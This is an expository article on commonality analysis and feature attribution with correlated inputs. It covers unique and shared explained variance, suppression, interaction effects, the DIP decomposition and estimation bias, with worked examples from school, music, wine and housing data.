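# Commonality analysis and feature attribution in neural networks with correlated inputs

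## How commonality analysis splits explained variance

A regression predicts one quantity, the target, from several others, the inputs. Commonality analysis is a statistical method that divides the variance in the target that the inputs explain together into parts unique to a single input and parts shared by two or more. Feature attribution is a newer and broader term for any method that scores each input's contribution to a model's prediction or accuracy. The model is now often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are tuned on examples. Both kinds of method have difficulty when inputs are correlated, because if two inputs contain much the same information about the target, it is unclear how much credit each should get for a good prediction.

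### Explained variance

A linear regression predicts a target that varies from case to case, such as pupils' test scores. Without information about individual pupils, the best guess for each one is the average score, and the variance of the scores is the average squared error of that guess. The regression improves on this guess by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results, with the coefficients chosen to minimize the average squared error. The explained variance is the resulting drop in average squared error.

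The notation v(S) stands for the variance explained by a set of inputs S. The value v(1) is what input 1 explains alone, v(1,2) is what inputs 1 and 2 explain together, and v of the empty set is zero. Dividing v(S) by the total variance of the target gives R², which runs from 0 to 1. The target in every example below has a variance of 1, so v(S) equals R².

Each v(S) comes from a new fit, the best predictor that uses only the inputs in S. It therefore depends on the kind of model as well as the data, since a flexible model may capture patterns in the same inputs that a linear model misses.

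The correlation between two inputs, written rho, measures how closely they follow one another on a scale from -1 to 1, and collinearity means strong correlation among inputs. When inputs are uncorrelated, their explained variances add up, v(1,2) = v(1) + v(2), so there is no shared variance to divide. When they are correlated, the sum of their separate explained variances is usually greater than the variance they explain jointly. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) points out that this happens because the sum counts the same variance more than once.

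### A question about the data and a question about the model

How much an input matters can mean how much it helps to predict the target when we are free to fit any model, which is a question about the data. It can also mean how much the output of one existing model depends on the input.

When inputs are correlated, how much a model uses an input can differ greatly from how well that input predicts the target in the data. Suppose that two inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Either one alone explains 0.36 of the variance, and the two together explain 0.379. The best linear model gives them equal coefficients of about 0.32. A second model, with a coefficient of 0.6 on the first input and zero on the second, explains only 0.019 less of the variance. The second input has no effect on this model's predictions, so an attribution score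 of zero is correct for the model. Zero would be badly wrong as a description of the data, because the second input alone predicts the target exactly as well as the first.

Commonality analysis addresses the question about the data. It fits new models to different sets of inputs, without starting from a particular model. Many attribution methods for neural networks instead start from a trained network and probe it. Nathans and colleagues argue that "variable importance" has no meaning until a researcher names the measure, and they advise against using it as a blanket term. The same advice applies to neural networks, where researchers often use a single list of scores to answer both the question about the data and the question about the trained network.

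### School data and the order of entry

Commonality analysis grew out of a dispute over American schools. *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a 1966 US Office of Education report known as the Coleman Report after its lead author, the sociologist James Coleman, concluded that spending per pupil and school facilities had very little relation to achievement. But home background and school resources were correlated, as children from better-off homes tended to go to better-equipped schools. The analysts entered home background into the regression first, then measured how much more of the variance in test scores school resources explained. This attributed the variance that either could explain to home background. Entering school resources first would have attributed that shared variance in the same data to schools instead.

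Bowles and Levin criticized the report for, among other things, using statistical techniques unsuited to interdependent inputs. Alexander Mood, one of the report's authors, and George Mayeske stopped choosing an order for the inputs. They calculated the disputed variance and reported it separately. Nathans and colleagues trace commonality analysis to Mood's papers of 1969 and 1971, a 1969 study by Mayeske and colleagues, and a 1967 paper by Newton and Spurrell.

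Order of entry was still a problem in ecology, where many researchers relied on stepwise regression, which adds or drops inputs one at a time. In *Using commonality analysis in multiple regressions*, Ray‐Mukherjee, Nimon and colleagues (2014) recommended the method to ecologists.

### Two inputs

A small example shows what changes hands when the order changes. Nalborczyk, in *Making sense of commonality analysis*, takes two inputs whose correlations with the target are r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.4, and whose correlation with each other is 0.3. For two inputs the joint explained variance follows from the correlations alone:

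v(1,2) = (r₁² + r₂² - 2 r₁ r₂ rho) / (1 - rho²)

In this example, the two inputs together explain 0.413 of the variance. If input 1 enters first, it explains 0.360 and input 2 adds 0.053. If input 2 enters first, it explains 0.160 and input 1 adds 0.253. Each input explains 0.107 more when it enters first than when it enters second.

That amount is the shared part, C, also called the commonality. What an input adds when it enters last is its unique part, U: the explained variance lost when someone drops that input and refits the model on the rest. In symbols:

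U₁ = v(1,2) - v(2)

U₂ = v(1,2) - v(1)

C = v(1) + v(2) - v(1,2)

The three parts add up to v(1,2) by construction. In Nalborczyk's example they are 0.253, 0.053 and 0.107.

The effect of collinearity is easiest to see when both inputs have the same correlation r with the target. Then v(1) = v(2) = r², and the formula for the joint fit simplifies:

v(1,2) = 2r²(1 - rho) / (1 - rho²) = 2r² / (1 + rho)

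Subtracting r² gives the unique part of each input, and subtracting the joint figure from 2r² gives the shared part:

U = 2r² / (1 + rho) - r² = r²(1 - rho) / (1 + rho)

C = 2r² - 2r² / (1 + rho) = 2r² rho / (1 + rho)

The table gives the results as multiples of r², the variance that either input explains by itself.

| rho | v(1,2) | U, each input | C | C as a share of v(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
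| 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.053 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 90% |

Each input on its own predicts the target equally well in all three rows, and only the correlation between the inputs changes. The unique part in the last row is a nineteenth of its size in the first. In this symmetrical case, the shared part's proportion of the explained variance is exactly rho. At a correlation of 0.9, which closely related measurements often reach, nine tenths of the explained variance therefore can't be assigned to either input alone.

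Percentages of this kind need a stated denominator. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (2018) uses a two-input commonality analysis to measure how much of the variance in brain responses a neural network's features explain in common with a description of a scene's affordances, the actions it makes possible. It reports C / (U + C), the shared part as a percentage of everything one input explains when used by itself. In the symmetrical case this equals 2 rho / (1 + rho), which is 67 percent at a correlation of 0.5. The table above gives 50 percent for the same split because its denominator is different.

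Why does the unique part collapse so fast? In 1968 the economists Cain and Watts, in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, gave a formula that separates two causes. For any number of inputs,

Uᵢ = bᵢ² (1 - Rᵢ²)

where bᵢ is the input's coefficient after rescaling all variables to a variance of 1, and Rᵢ² is the share of the input's own variance that the other inputs predict. At rho = 0.9 the coefficient is still 0.53r, against r with no correlation, so it has fallen by roughly half. The second factor is 1 - 0.81 = 0.19. An input with a sizeable coefficient can have a tiny unique part simply because it hardly ever varies independently of its neighbour.

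Cain and Watts concluded from this that unique explained variance, which the Coleman Report had used to measure the "strength" of school factors, is no use for deciding a school budget. It compares inputs in steps whose size depends on how much each input happened to vary, independently of the others, in one sample. They argued that a budget decision should instead rest on the expected change in achievement from spending a given sum on one input rather than another. Estimating that change requires a coefficient from a well-founded causal model, scaled by cost. Their objection also applies to shared explained variance. Mood and Mayeske's method removes the arbitrary order of entry, but it still divides up explained variance, which does not show what would happen if someone changed an input.

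### Three inputs, and the cost of more

The general procedure is to fit a separate regression on every non-empty subset of the inputs, write down each v(S), and subtract. Three inputs need seven fits: three with one input, three with two, and one with all three. The seven results yield seven parts. Those for input 1, for the pair 1 and 2, and for all three are:

U₁ = v(1,2,3) - v(2,3)

C₁₂ = v(1,3) + v(2,3) - v(3) - v(1,2,3)

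C₁₂₃ = v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(1,2) - v(1,3) - v(2,3) + v(1,2,3)

The other four follow by swapping the input numbers. C₁₂ differs from the C of the two-input case. That earlier shared part, v(1) + v(2) - v(1,2), now equals C₁₂ + C₁₂₃, because input 3 may also provide some of what inputs 1 and 2 have in common. Adding an input can therefore change every part, including the unique ones.

All the formulas follow one rule. The part that belongs to a set T is a sum with one term for each subset of T, including the empty one. Each term is the variance explained by that subset together with all the inputs outside T, with a plus sign if the subset has an odd number of members and a minus sign if it has an even number. For the pair 1 and 2, this gives -v(3) + v(1,3) + v(2,3) - v(1,2,3), as above.

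The calculation also works in reverse, recovering the fits from the parts, which is useful for checking other people's tables. The variance that a set of inputs explains is the sum of all parts that involve at least one of its members. For example, with three inputs, the variance that input 1 explains is v(1) = U₁ + C₁₂ + C₁₃ + C₁₂₃.

Commonality analysis with k inputs produces 2^k - 1 parts and requires as many fits, which is 15 for four inputs, 31 for five, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. For linear regression the computation is manageable up to a point, and Nathans and colleagues list packages that do it, but the output becomes hard to read sooner. Nobody can absorb a table of 1,023 parts, most of them shared among five or so inputs. One remedy is to treat a block of related inputs, such as all the measures of home background, as a single unit, since v(S) is just as well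 defined for blocks. This reduces the number of parts but leaves the credit within each block undivided.

Another option is to calculate only the unique parts, which takes k + 1 fits, one with all the inputs and one more for each input left out. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* does this to compare neural networks as accounts of activity in the visual cortex. It calculates one network's unique variance by subtracting what the other network explains alone from what the two explain jointly. Subtracting all the unique parts from v of the full set gives the total of the shared parts, but doesn't show which inputs share what.

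The number of input subsets matters more for neural networks than for regressions. A full commonality analysis of a network with ten inputs, done by refitting, takes 1,023 training runs, and each run adds some random error to the subtractions. The Shapley value, an input's average added value over all orders in which the inputs could be added, uses the same subsets and so requires as many runs.

### Seven parts of a musical judgement

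Battcock and Schutz (2021), in *Emotion and expertise*, used commonality analysis to study how listeners hear emotion in music. In their first experiment, 30 people with at least six years of musical training heard the opening eight measures of all 48 pieces in Book 1 of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* and rated how positive or negative each excerpt sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis predicted each excerpt's average rating from three inputs: attack rate (notes struck per second), mode (major or minor) and pitch height (the average pitch, weighted by note duration). Attack rate and mode had a correlation of 0.43, since the major pieces tend to be faster. Pitch height was only weakly related to either.

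The three inputs explained 0.8334 of the variance in the ratings, divided as follows.

| Part | Explained variance | Percent of the total explained |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate only | 0.1233 | 14.80 |
| Mode only | 0.3239 | 38.86 |
| Pitch height only | 0.0254 | 3.05 |
| Attack rate and mode | 0.3350 | 40.20 |
| Attack rate and pitch height | -0.0179 | -2.15 |
| Mode and pitch height | 0.0684 | 8.21 |
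| All three | -0.0247 | -2.97 |
| Total | 0.8334 | 100 |

The last part is negative here, but Battcock and Schutz's published table gives it as 0.0247, without a minus sign. This must be a slip. The first six parts add up to 0.8581, and subtracting 0.0247 gives the correct total of 0.8334, whereas adding it gives 0.8828. The percentage in the same row is also negative, as is the entire 95 percent interval, which runs from -0.026 to -0.021.

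The parts must always add up, so the same test is worth running on any commonality table. In the paper's second experiment, which used excerpts of varying length cut to end in their home key, the test reveals the same missing sign in the analysis of arousal, the energy that listeners heard in the music. It also reveals a discrepancy in that experiment's table for positive and negative emotion, where the unique part of pitch height is given as 0.0014, but its interval starts at 0.002 and its percentage would fit a value near 0.014. These problems don't affect the paper's main conclusions, but anyone who used the figures in further calculations would get wrong results.

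Applying the rule in reverse to the corrected table recovers the fits behind it. Attack rate alone explains 0.416 of the variance in the ratings, mode alone 0.703 and pitch height alone 0.051. An analyst who entered attack rate first would credit it with half of the variance the model explains, while one who entered it last would credit it with 0.123, or about 15 percent. The order also decides which of the two main cues gets more credit. If mode enters first, it gets 0.703 and attack rate then adds 0.105. But if attack rate enters first, it gets 0.416 and mode then adds only 0.392, even though mode has the largest unique part and explains the most alone.

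The split also depends on the target, as the arousal ratings in the first experiment show. The excerpts and the correlations among the inputs were the same, but attack rate now had a unique part of 0.343 out of a total of 0.543, and mode had a unique part of 0.019. Going by the published parts, mode alone would explain 0.194 of the variance in arousal, nearly all of it shared with attack rate. A researcher who had measured only mode would therefore have reported that it predicted fairly well how energetic the Bach excerpts sound.

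Battcock and Schutz studied whether training changes which cues people use. Mode had a unique part of 0.324 among trained listeners and 0.205 among untrained listeners from an earlier experiment. The two groups' regression coefficients did not differ significantly for any cue. Battcock and Schutz preferred the unique parts because these account for the correlation between mode and attack rate, and they concluded that trained listeners give mode more weight.

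The listener here takes the place of the network, as an unknown function that turns music into a rating, and the aim is to find out what that function responds to. Commonality analysis uses the data to do this, but it can't divide the largest item in the table, the 40 percent that attack rate and mode share, between the two cues. Because speed and mode go together in Bach's pieces, a listener who attended to only one of them would also produce shared variance of this kind. The unique parts are evidence that these listeners responded to both. To find out how the 40 percent divides, a researcher would need more than these 48 pieces as played and would have to break the correlation, for instance by having a pianist play the same pieces at other speeds.

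The two negative entries are small here, but they cannot be amounts of variance that the inputs share, because an amount of variance cannot be less than zero. Negative entries arise from suppression, in which inputs explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

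## What the shared part means and when it misleads

Suppression produced two small negative entries in Battcock and Schutz's table, and it can produce large ones in other data. We can see when this happens by writing the parts in terms of each input's effect on the target. We assume for now that the data are unlimited, so every v(S) is exact and any remaining difficulty is in interpreting the parts.

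### The shared part in terms of coefficients

Let the target be

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is rho, and the noise is independent of both. With both inputs available, the explained variance is simply the variance of b₁x₁ + b₂x₂:

v(1,2) = b₁² + b₂² + 2 rho b₁b₂

With only input 1 available, the best guess for x₂ is rho x₁, so the best prediction of the target is (b₁ + rho b₂)x₁. The same reasoning applies to input 2, which gives

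v(1) = (b₁ + rho b₂)²

v(2) = (b₂ + rho b₁)²

Subtracting in the usual way gives the parts:

U₁ = b₁²(1 - rho²)

U₂ = b₂²(1 - rho²)

C = rho²(b₁² + b₂²) + 2 rho b₁b₂

The unique parts are the two-input case of Cain and Watts's formula. Each depends on only one coefficient, while the shared part depends on both. The shared part's first term can't be negative, but its second term is negative whenever the product of the coefficients has the opposite sign to the inputs' correlation, for example when two positively correlated inputs have opposite effects on the target.

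The table gives three cases with rho = 0.8. The entries are amounts of variance, since the noise could be of any size.

| b₁ | b₂ | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | U₁ | U₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.8 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.23 | -0.23 |

When b₂ is 0, a network that had learned the function perfectly would ignore input 2. The shared part is still 0.64, almost two thirds of the explained variance, because input 2 is strongly correlated with input 1. A large C is therefore no evidence that the network uses both inputs, and a method that divided C equally would credit input 2 with 0.32.

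When b₂ is -0.5, both inputs affect the target and they are strongly correlated, but C is exactly zero. Two uncorrelated inputs with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3 would produce the same row, with explained variances of 0.36 and 0.09 separately and 0.45 together. Increasing input 2 lowers the prediction in the first dataset and raises it in the second. Explained variances alone can't distinguish the two datasets, but checking the correlation between the inputs would.

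C is the sum of the two inputs' separate predictive values minus their predictive value together. Several different things can affect this difference. C does not measure how correlated the inputs are or how much a model uses them jointly.

### How suppression works

When b₂ is -0.8, input 2 explains nothing by itself, yet adding it to input 1 raises the explained variance from 0.13 to 0.36. This looks odd until one imagines input 1 as the reading of an instrument that suffers from interference:

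x₁ = 0.6z + 0.8x₂

Here z is a hidden quantity that drives the target, and x₂ is interference unrelated to z. The target is 0.6z plus noise. The interference can't predict the target on its own, and the reading predicts it poorly because 64 percent of the reading's variance is interference. But a model with both inputs can subtract 0.8x₂ from the reading and recover 0.6z. Nathans and colleagues describe this as "purifying" the other input of irrelevant variance. They warn that a suppressor such as x₂ can have a large coefficient without being directly related to the target, so researchers may mistake it for a predictor in its own right. Some benchmarks for attribution methods deliberately add suppressors to the data for this reason.

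The same numbers can come from a different causal structure. Suppose raising input 2 by one unit raises input 1 by 0.8 and directly lowers the target by 0.8, while raising input 1 by one unit raises the target by 1. The two effects of input 2 on the target cancel, so its correlation with the target is again zero. All the correlations and parts match those of the instrument example, but interventions have different effects. Tampering with the instrument's reading would not change the target, whereas changing input 1 in the second structure would.

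*Synergy, suppression and immorality* (2015) links suppression to another causal graph, in which the target and the suppressor are independent causes of the remaining input. That input is a symptom of the target, as a fever is of an infection, and the suppressor is something else that causes the same symptom.

Positive shared parts are just as ambiguous. The C of 0.64 in the table would be the same whether input 1 influenced both input 2 and the target or input 2 influenced the target only through input 1. Changing input 2 would affect the target only in the second case.

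At rho = 0.8, C is negative when the coefficients have opposite signs and the smaller is more than half the size of the larger. At rho = 0.3, the smaller need only be more than about 15 percent of the larger. C can therefore be negative without strong collinearity, but only if the effects oppose the correlation.

Some researchers instead use "suppression" for a coefficient whose sign is the opposite of the input's own correlation with the target. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) takes the condition for this sign reversal from a 2005 paper by Friedman and Wall. If all the correlations are positive, the weaker predictor's coefficient turns negative once rho exceeds the ratio of its correlation with the target to the stronger predictor's. In the middle row of the table, this ratio is 0.5. If each input's correlation with the target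 stayed fixed as rho increased, the coefficient would change sign at rho = 0.5, but C would fall below zero only after rho = 0.8. Between those values, the shared part looks like ordinary overlap, although the weaker predictor's coefficient is already negative. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* connects this kind of reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction once the analyst accounts for another variable.

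### The DIP decomposition

A neural network can learn curves and also interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Its version of C therefore has more components. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) extends commonality analysis to such functions with a method called DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies").

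They start from f, the best possible predictor of the target from both inputs, whatever its shape. They then find the best additive predictor, g = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), in which each input has its own curve and the two curves simply add up. The difference h = f - g is the pure interaction, the part of f that no sum of separate curves can reproduce. In the notation used here, their result is

C = Var(E[g₁ | x₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | x₁]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂) - Var(h)

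where E[g₁ | x₂] is the best prediction of input 1's contribution from the value of input 2. König and colleagues work with -C, which they call the cooperative impact, so their signs are the other way round.

The first two terms together are the cross-predictability, the variance in each input's contribution that the other input could reproduce. The main-effect covariance, 2 Cov(g₁, g₂), is positive if the two contributions tend to push the prediction the same way in the same cases, and negative if they tend to offset each other. Var(h) is the interaction surplus, the explained variance that a model without an interaction cannot capture.

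For a linear function there is no h, and the other terms become the two terms of the earlier formula. The cross-predictability is rho²(b₁² + b₂²), and the covariance is 2 rho b₁b₂. The zero in the middle row of the table is the sum of a cross-predictability of 0.80 and a covariance of −0.80.

König and colleagues prove that the split is unique under mild conditions. Computing it requires three fits besides the full model, one for each input alone and one for the additive model. The interaction surplus is the explained variance of the full model minus that of the additive model. The method also works for two groups of inputs, where the additive model may contain any interaction within a group.

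Their illustrations concern the points that students score in an exam. Each input is a yes-or-no fact that holds for half the students.

| What determines the points | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | C | Cross-predictability | Covariance | Interaction surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework (4 points) plus long study (4 points) | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Homework (4 points) plus review session (2 points) | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | -0.75 | 1.25 | -2 | 0 |
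| Homework or long study (8 points for either or both) | 9 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the first example, students who do their homework also tend to study for at least ten hours, and 75 percent of students do both or neither. Either fact can often be inferred from the other, so the shared part, C, is 6 out of an explained variance of 12.

The review session reverses the pattern. Students who did their homework tend to skip it, and only 25 percent of students did both or neither. Attending is worth two points, but those who attended and those who stayed away both average three points, because most of those who stayed away had done their homework. Attendance therefore explains nothing on its own, but it adds 0.75 once homework is in the model. The session is worth two points to every student, so there is no interaction.

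In the last example the two facts are again homework and long study, with the same 75 percent agreement, but either one is enough for full marks. The additive part of the function is the same as in the first example, apart from a constant, and v(1), v(2), the cross-predictability and the covariance are also unchanged. The interaction adds 3 to what the inputs explain together, so C falls from 6 to 3 even though the inputs overlap as much as before.

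### When the forces cancel

Interaction lowers C and overlap usually raises it, so C may be near zero even when both are substantial. König and colleagues give the example y = x₁ + x₂ + c x₁x₂ with normally distributed inputs. If c and the correlation are both zero, each input explains half the variance and C is zero. The same is true if c is √6 and the correlation is 0.5, but then the interaction surplus is 0.26 of the total variance, and cross-predictability (0.07) and covariance (0.19) offset it exactly.

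The product term has a variance of 7.5 out of a total of 10.5, but the surplus is only 0.26 because a pair of curves in x₁² and x₂² can approximate much of the product when the inputs are correlated. DIP counts only the remaining variance of 2.7 as interaction, so the size of an interaction in this sense depends on the data as well as the formula.

They also construct three functions of two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, chosen so that input 1 explains 70 percent of the variance, input 2 explains 30 percent and both together explain everything. C is zero each time. Applying the DIP formulas to the three functions gives these shares of the variance:

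| Function | Cross-predictability | Covariance | Interaction surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | -0.13 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Function A has no interaction, while an interaction accounts for more than a quarter of function C's variance. Attribution methods that work only from explained variances cannot detect this difference, whether they use unique parts or Shapley values. This problem is more serious than the ambiguity in the linear case, because reporting the correlation between the inputs no longer resolves it. DIP avoids the problem by fitting the additive model, which provides information that no table of v(S) contains.

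Another example shows that highly correlated inputs can share no information about the target. Two two-digit numbers always have the same first digit but independent last digits, and the target is the sum of the last digits. The numbers have a correlation of 0.99. A flexible model can recover each last digit, so each number explains half the variance in the target. The shared part, C, is zero because the numbers have only their first digit in common, and it is irrelevant to the target. A linear model can't isolate the last digits. It explains about half a percent of the variance, and 99 percent of that is shared. Anyone who compared a linear regression with a network on these data would get opposite answers about sharing, each correct for its own class of models.

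### Why the shared part is not an interaction

"Shared", "joint" and "common" all suggest that the inputs do something together, and readers often mistake C for an interaction. The Quebec Centre for Biodiversity Science's tutorial *Variation partitioning* warns against this, using data on fish communities. Water chemistry alone accounts for 24.1 percent of the variation in species composition and topography alone for 11.2 percent. The shared part is 23.3 percent, which the tutorial describes as an overlap, not an interaction effect.

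Sharing and interaction are nearly opposites. Either input can supply shared information, so having both is partly redundant. When inputs interact, some of the information is available only from both together. Sharing also requires the inputs to be statistically dependent, while interactions can occur between independent inputs too. The linear functions in the first table contain no interactions, yet their shared parts range from -0.23 to 0.64.

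Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the target is 1 if exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. The target's variance is 0.25, so v(1) = v(2) = 0, v(1,2) = 0.25 and C = -0.25. The inputs are uncorrelated, so the negative shared part comes entirely from their interaction.

With three inputs, the sign of a shared part does not reliably show whether the inputs overlap (positive) or complement one another (negative). Suppose the target is 1 if the number of heads among three coins is odd, and 0 otherwise. No single coin or pair of coins predicts anything, but all three together explain a variance of 0.25. The formulas for three inputs then give a unique part of 0.25 for each coin, -0.25 for each pair and +0.25 for all three. The +0.25 for all three looks like variance that the coins share, but the coins are independent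 and none has predictive value alone.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the same three-input function to criticize the pairwise interaction scores used on neural networks. Researchers usually read a positive score as two inputs complementing each other and a negative score as overlap. Aghilar and colleagues prove that for this function some well-known scores are zero for every pair, which misses the interaction, while others are plus or minus a quarter, which attributes a three-way effect to pairs that have none. They note that the proof covers only this function and is not a general impossibility result. Their alternative reports separate unique, redundant (overlapping) and synergistic (complementary) amounts for each input. They keep negative unique amounts instead of setting them to zero, because a negative amount shows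 that an input can make a trained network's prediction worse in some combinations.

### Wine and house prices

These effects are easy to find in real data. König and colleagues apply DIP to data on about 6,500 wines, predicting a quality score from ten chemical and physical measurements. They first compute each measurement's unique part, which machine learning researchers call its LOCO ("leave one covariate out") score. By this score, density and residual sugar matter most, and citric acidity is irrelevant.

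Both conclusions need correcting. Citric acidity is one of the best predictors when used alone, but it shares most of its contribution with volatile acidity, so leaving it out barely worsens the predictions. Residual sugar predicts little alone, and its high score comes from its relationship with other measurements, particularly density.

This happens because sugar makes wine denser (correlation 0.55), and denser wines tend to get lower scores (-0.30). Sugar has almost no overall correlation with quality (-0.03), but among wines of similar density, sweeter ones tend to score higher (average correlation 0.17). The suppression appears even in a linear model. Using the three overall correlations in the two-input formula, density alone explains 0.090 of the variance, sugar alone explains 0.001, and the two together explain 0.116, so C is about -0.025.

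In the California housing data, which give median house prices for about 20,400 districts in 1990, longitude and latitude interact strongly and have the highest LOCO scores. Neither is very useful alone, but together they give a district's location, and DIP attributes most of their scores to the interaction surplus. Income and proximity to the ocean get low LOCO scores even though both are useful alone, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

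DIP results also depend on which inputs are in the comparison. Interactions played a larger role when König and colleagues paired residual sugar with one other measurement at a time than when they compared it with all the rest at once. In a pair, an interaction sometimes accounts for variation that a missing measurement would otherwise explain.

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, raise a different objection. An input can overlap with one neighbour and have a suppression relationship with another, and DIP's single dependence term adds the two together. Their method finds the set of other inputs that makes an input's added value smallest and the set that makes it largest. The drop from the input's value alone to the minimum is its redundancy, and the rise from its value alone to the maximum is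 its synergy. In the wine data, density has both high redundancy and high synergy, overlapping with some measurements and complementing residual sugar. In a simulated particle detector, momentum alone does little to distinguish protons from pions, but it becomes useful alongside velocity, probably because the two together reveal the particle's mass.

This helps when there are many inputs. With only two, the first input has just two added values to compare, v(1) and U₁, so the method can only show the sign of C. For the linear case with coefficients of 1 and -0.5, it would show no redundancy and no synergy. It also combines synergy from correlation and synergy from interaction into one quantity, whereas DIP separates them. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, which seems right.

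### The case for reporting every part

Supporters of commonality analysis consider negative parts an advantage. *Commonality Analysis*, which presents software for the calculation, argues that the full table shows where suppression and collinearity occur and how large their effects are. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012) makes the same argument with a worked example, a regression on three inputs that explains 0.301 of the variance.

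| Input | Explains alone | Unique part | Coefficient | Dominance weight | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.517 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.034 | -0.198 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The last two columns come from methods that give each input one score and make the scores add up to the total. A dominance weight averages what an input adds to different sets of other inputs, and relative weights give almost the same result by a different calculation. The commonality table shows that input 2 is uncorrelated with the target and helps by removing irrelevant variation from the other two inputs. Its unique part is 0.034, but the parts it shares with input 1 and input 3 are -0.030 and -0.010, and a small three-way part brings its total to zero. Without input 2, the unique part of input 1 would fall from 0.234 to 0.204. The dominance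 and relative weights make input 2 look like an ordinary weak predictor.

*Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* uses negative shared parts as evidence of suppression. Every shared part that involved gender was negative, which supported the view that gender was a suppressor for the other predictors, an intelligence test and a measure of visual sensitivity.

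For linear regression, the defence is sound within limits. It is strongest when the correlations and coefficients are reported beside the parts, as the 2012 paper recommends, because they separate cases that explained variances alone cannot distinguish. The paper also concedes that no such table can repair a badly specified model or establish cause and effect. The concession about the model matters more for a neural network, since functions A, B and C above have identical tables and identical correlations between the inputs, and telling them apart also requires the additive fit.

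Strong collinearity also makes the signs of shared parts hard to interpret. In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) compared brain responses to 96 pictures of food with ratings of the same food. The similarity patterns for perceived calories and perceived healthiness had a correlation of 0.87, so the team relied mainly on the unique parts.

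However, suppression can also affect unique parts. Marrazzo and colleagues found no correspondence with perceived calories in the brain's primary visual cortex until they controlled for perceived healthiness, when a small positive one appeared. They attributed it to suppression and declined to conclude that this early visual area encodes calories. Unique parts can also understate an input's importance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives an example in which both inputs get a score of zero regardless of their effects on the target.

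## Estimating the parts from finite and noisy data

The parts are calculated by subtracting estimates of v(S), so they inherit errors from several fits. Even with two inputs, C combines the errors of three fits. Some of these errors shrink as the sample grows, but those caused by mismeasured inputs do not.

### Upward bias

Least-squares regression explains some of the variance in a sample even when the inputs are pure noise, because it fits its coefficients to chance patterns. With k irrelevant inputs and n cases, R² averages k / (n - 1). For 20 irrelevant inputs and 101 cases, the average is 0.20.

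Peres‐Neto, Legendre and Dray (2006) showed that this kind of bias affected the way ecologists partitioned variation, and they provided unbiased estimators. Their setting was canonical analysis, a form of regression that predicts many targets at once, such as the abundances of many species. For a single target, the standard correction is adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 - (1 - R²)(n - 1) / (n - k - 1)

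Suppose there are two blocks of ten inputs each and 51 cases.

| | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | U, each block | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Corrected | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The correction removes the unique contribution that each block seemed to make. C doesn't change, because the joint fit has as many coefficients as the two separate fits combined, so its bias is about equal to the sum of theirs and the biases cancel. They cancel exactly on average for pure noise and approximately for informative inputs. Uncorrected tables therefore mainly overstate the unique parts, especially those of large blocks.

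The correction can also make a part slightly negative by chance, so a small negative value in a corrected table is weak evidence of suppression.

### Sampling error and tests

Even an unbiased estimate of C can be far off in a particular sample. Researchers usually check a regression result with an F test, which compares the variance explained per degree of freedom with the variance left unexplained. A term's degrees of freedom are the number of coefficients it adds to the model. If the blocks have m₁ and m₂ inputs, U₁ has m₁ degrees of freedom and U₂ has m₂. C has m₁ + m₂ - (m₁ + m₂) = 0, so its F statistic is undefined. Legendre concludes in *Diagrams and Procedures for Partition of Variation* that researchers can test the unique parts and the complete fits but not a shared part on its own.

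C still has a sampling error, which we can estimate. In the earlier example, two inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and 0.9 with each other, so C is 0.341 and each unique part is 0.019. For 100 cases of normally distributed data, the large-sample formula for correlations gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.07 for C and about 0.02 for each unique part, which is as large as the part itself. When inputs are strongly collinear, the standard error of C can be much smaller relative to its size than those of the unique parts.

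If the errors of the three fits were independent, the standard error of C would be about 0.13. The actual standard error is about half that because all three fits use the same cases, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel. Scoring the fits on different cases would remove this advantage, as would random differences between retrained networks.

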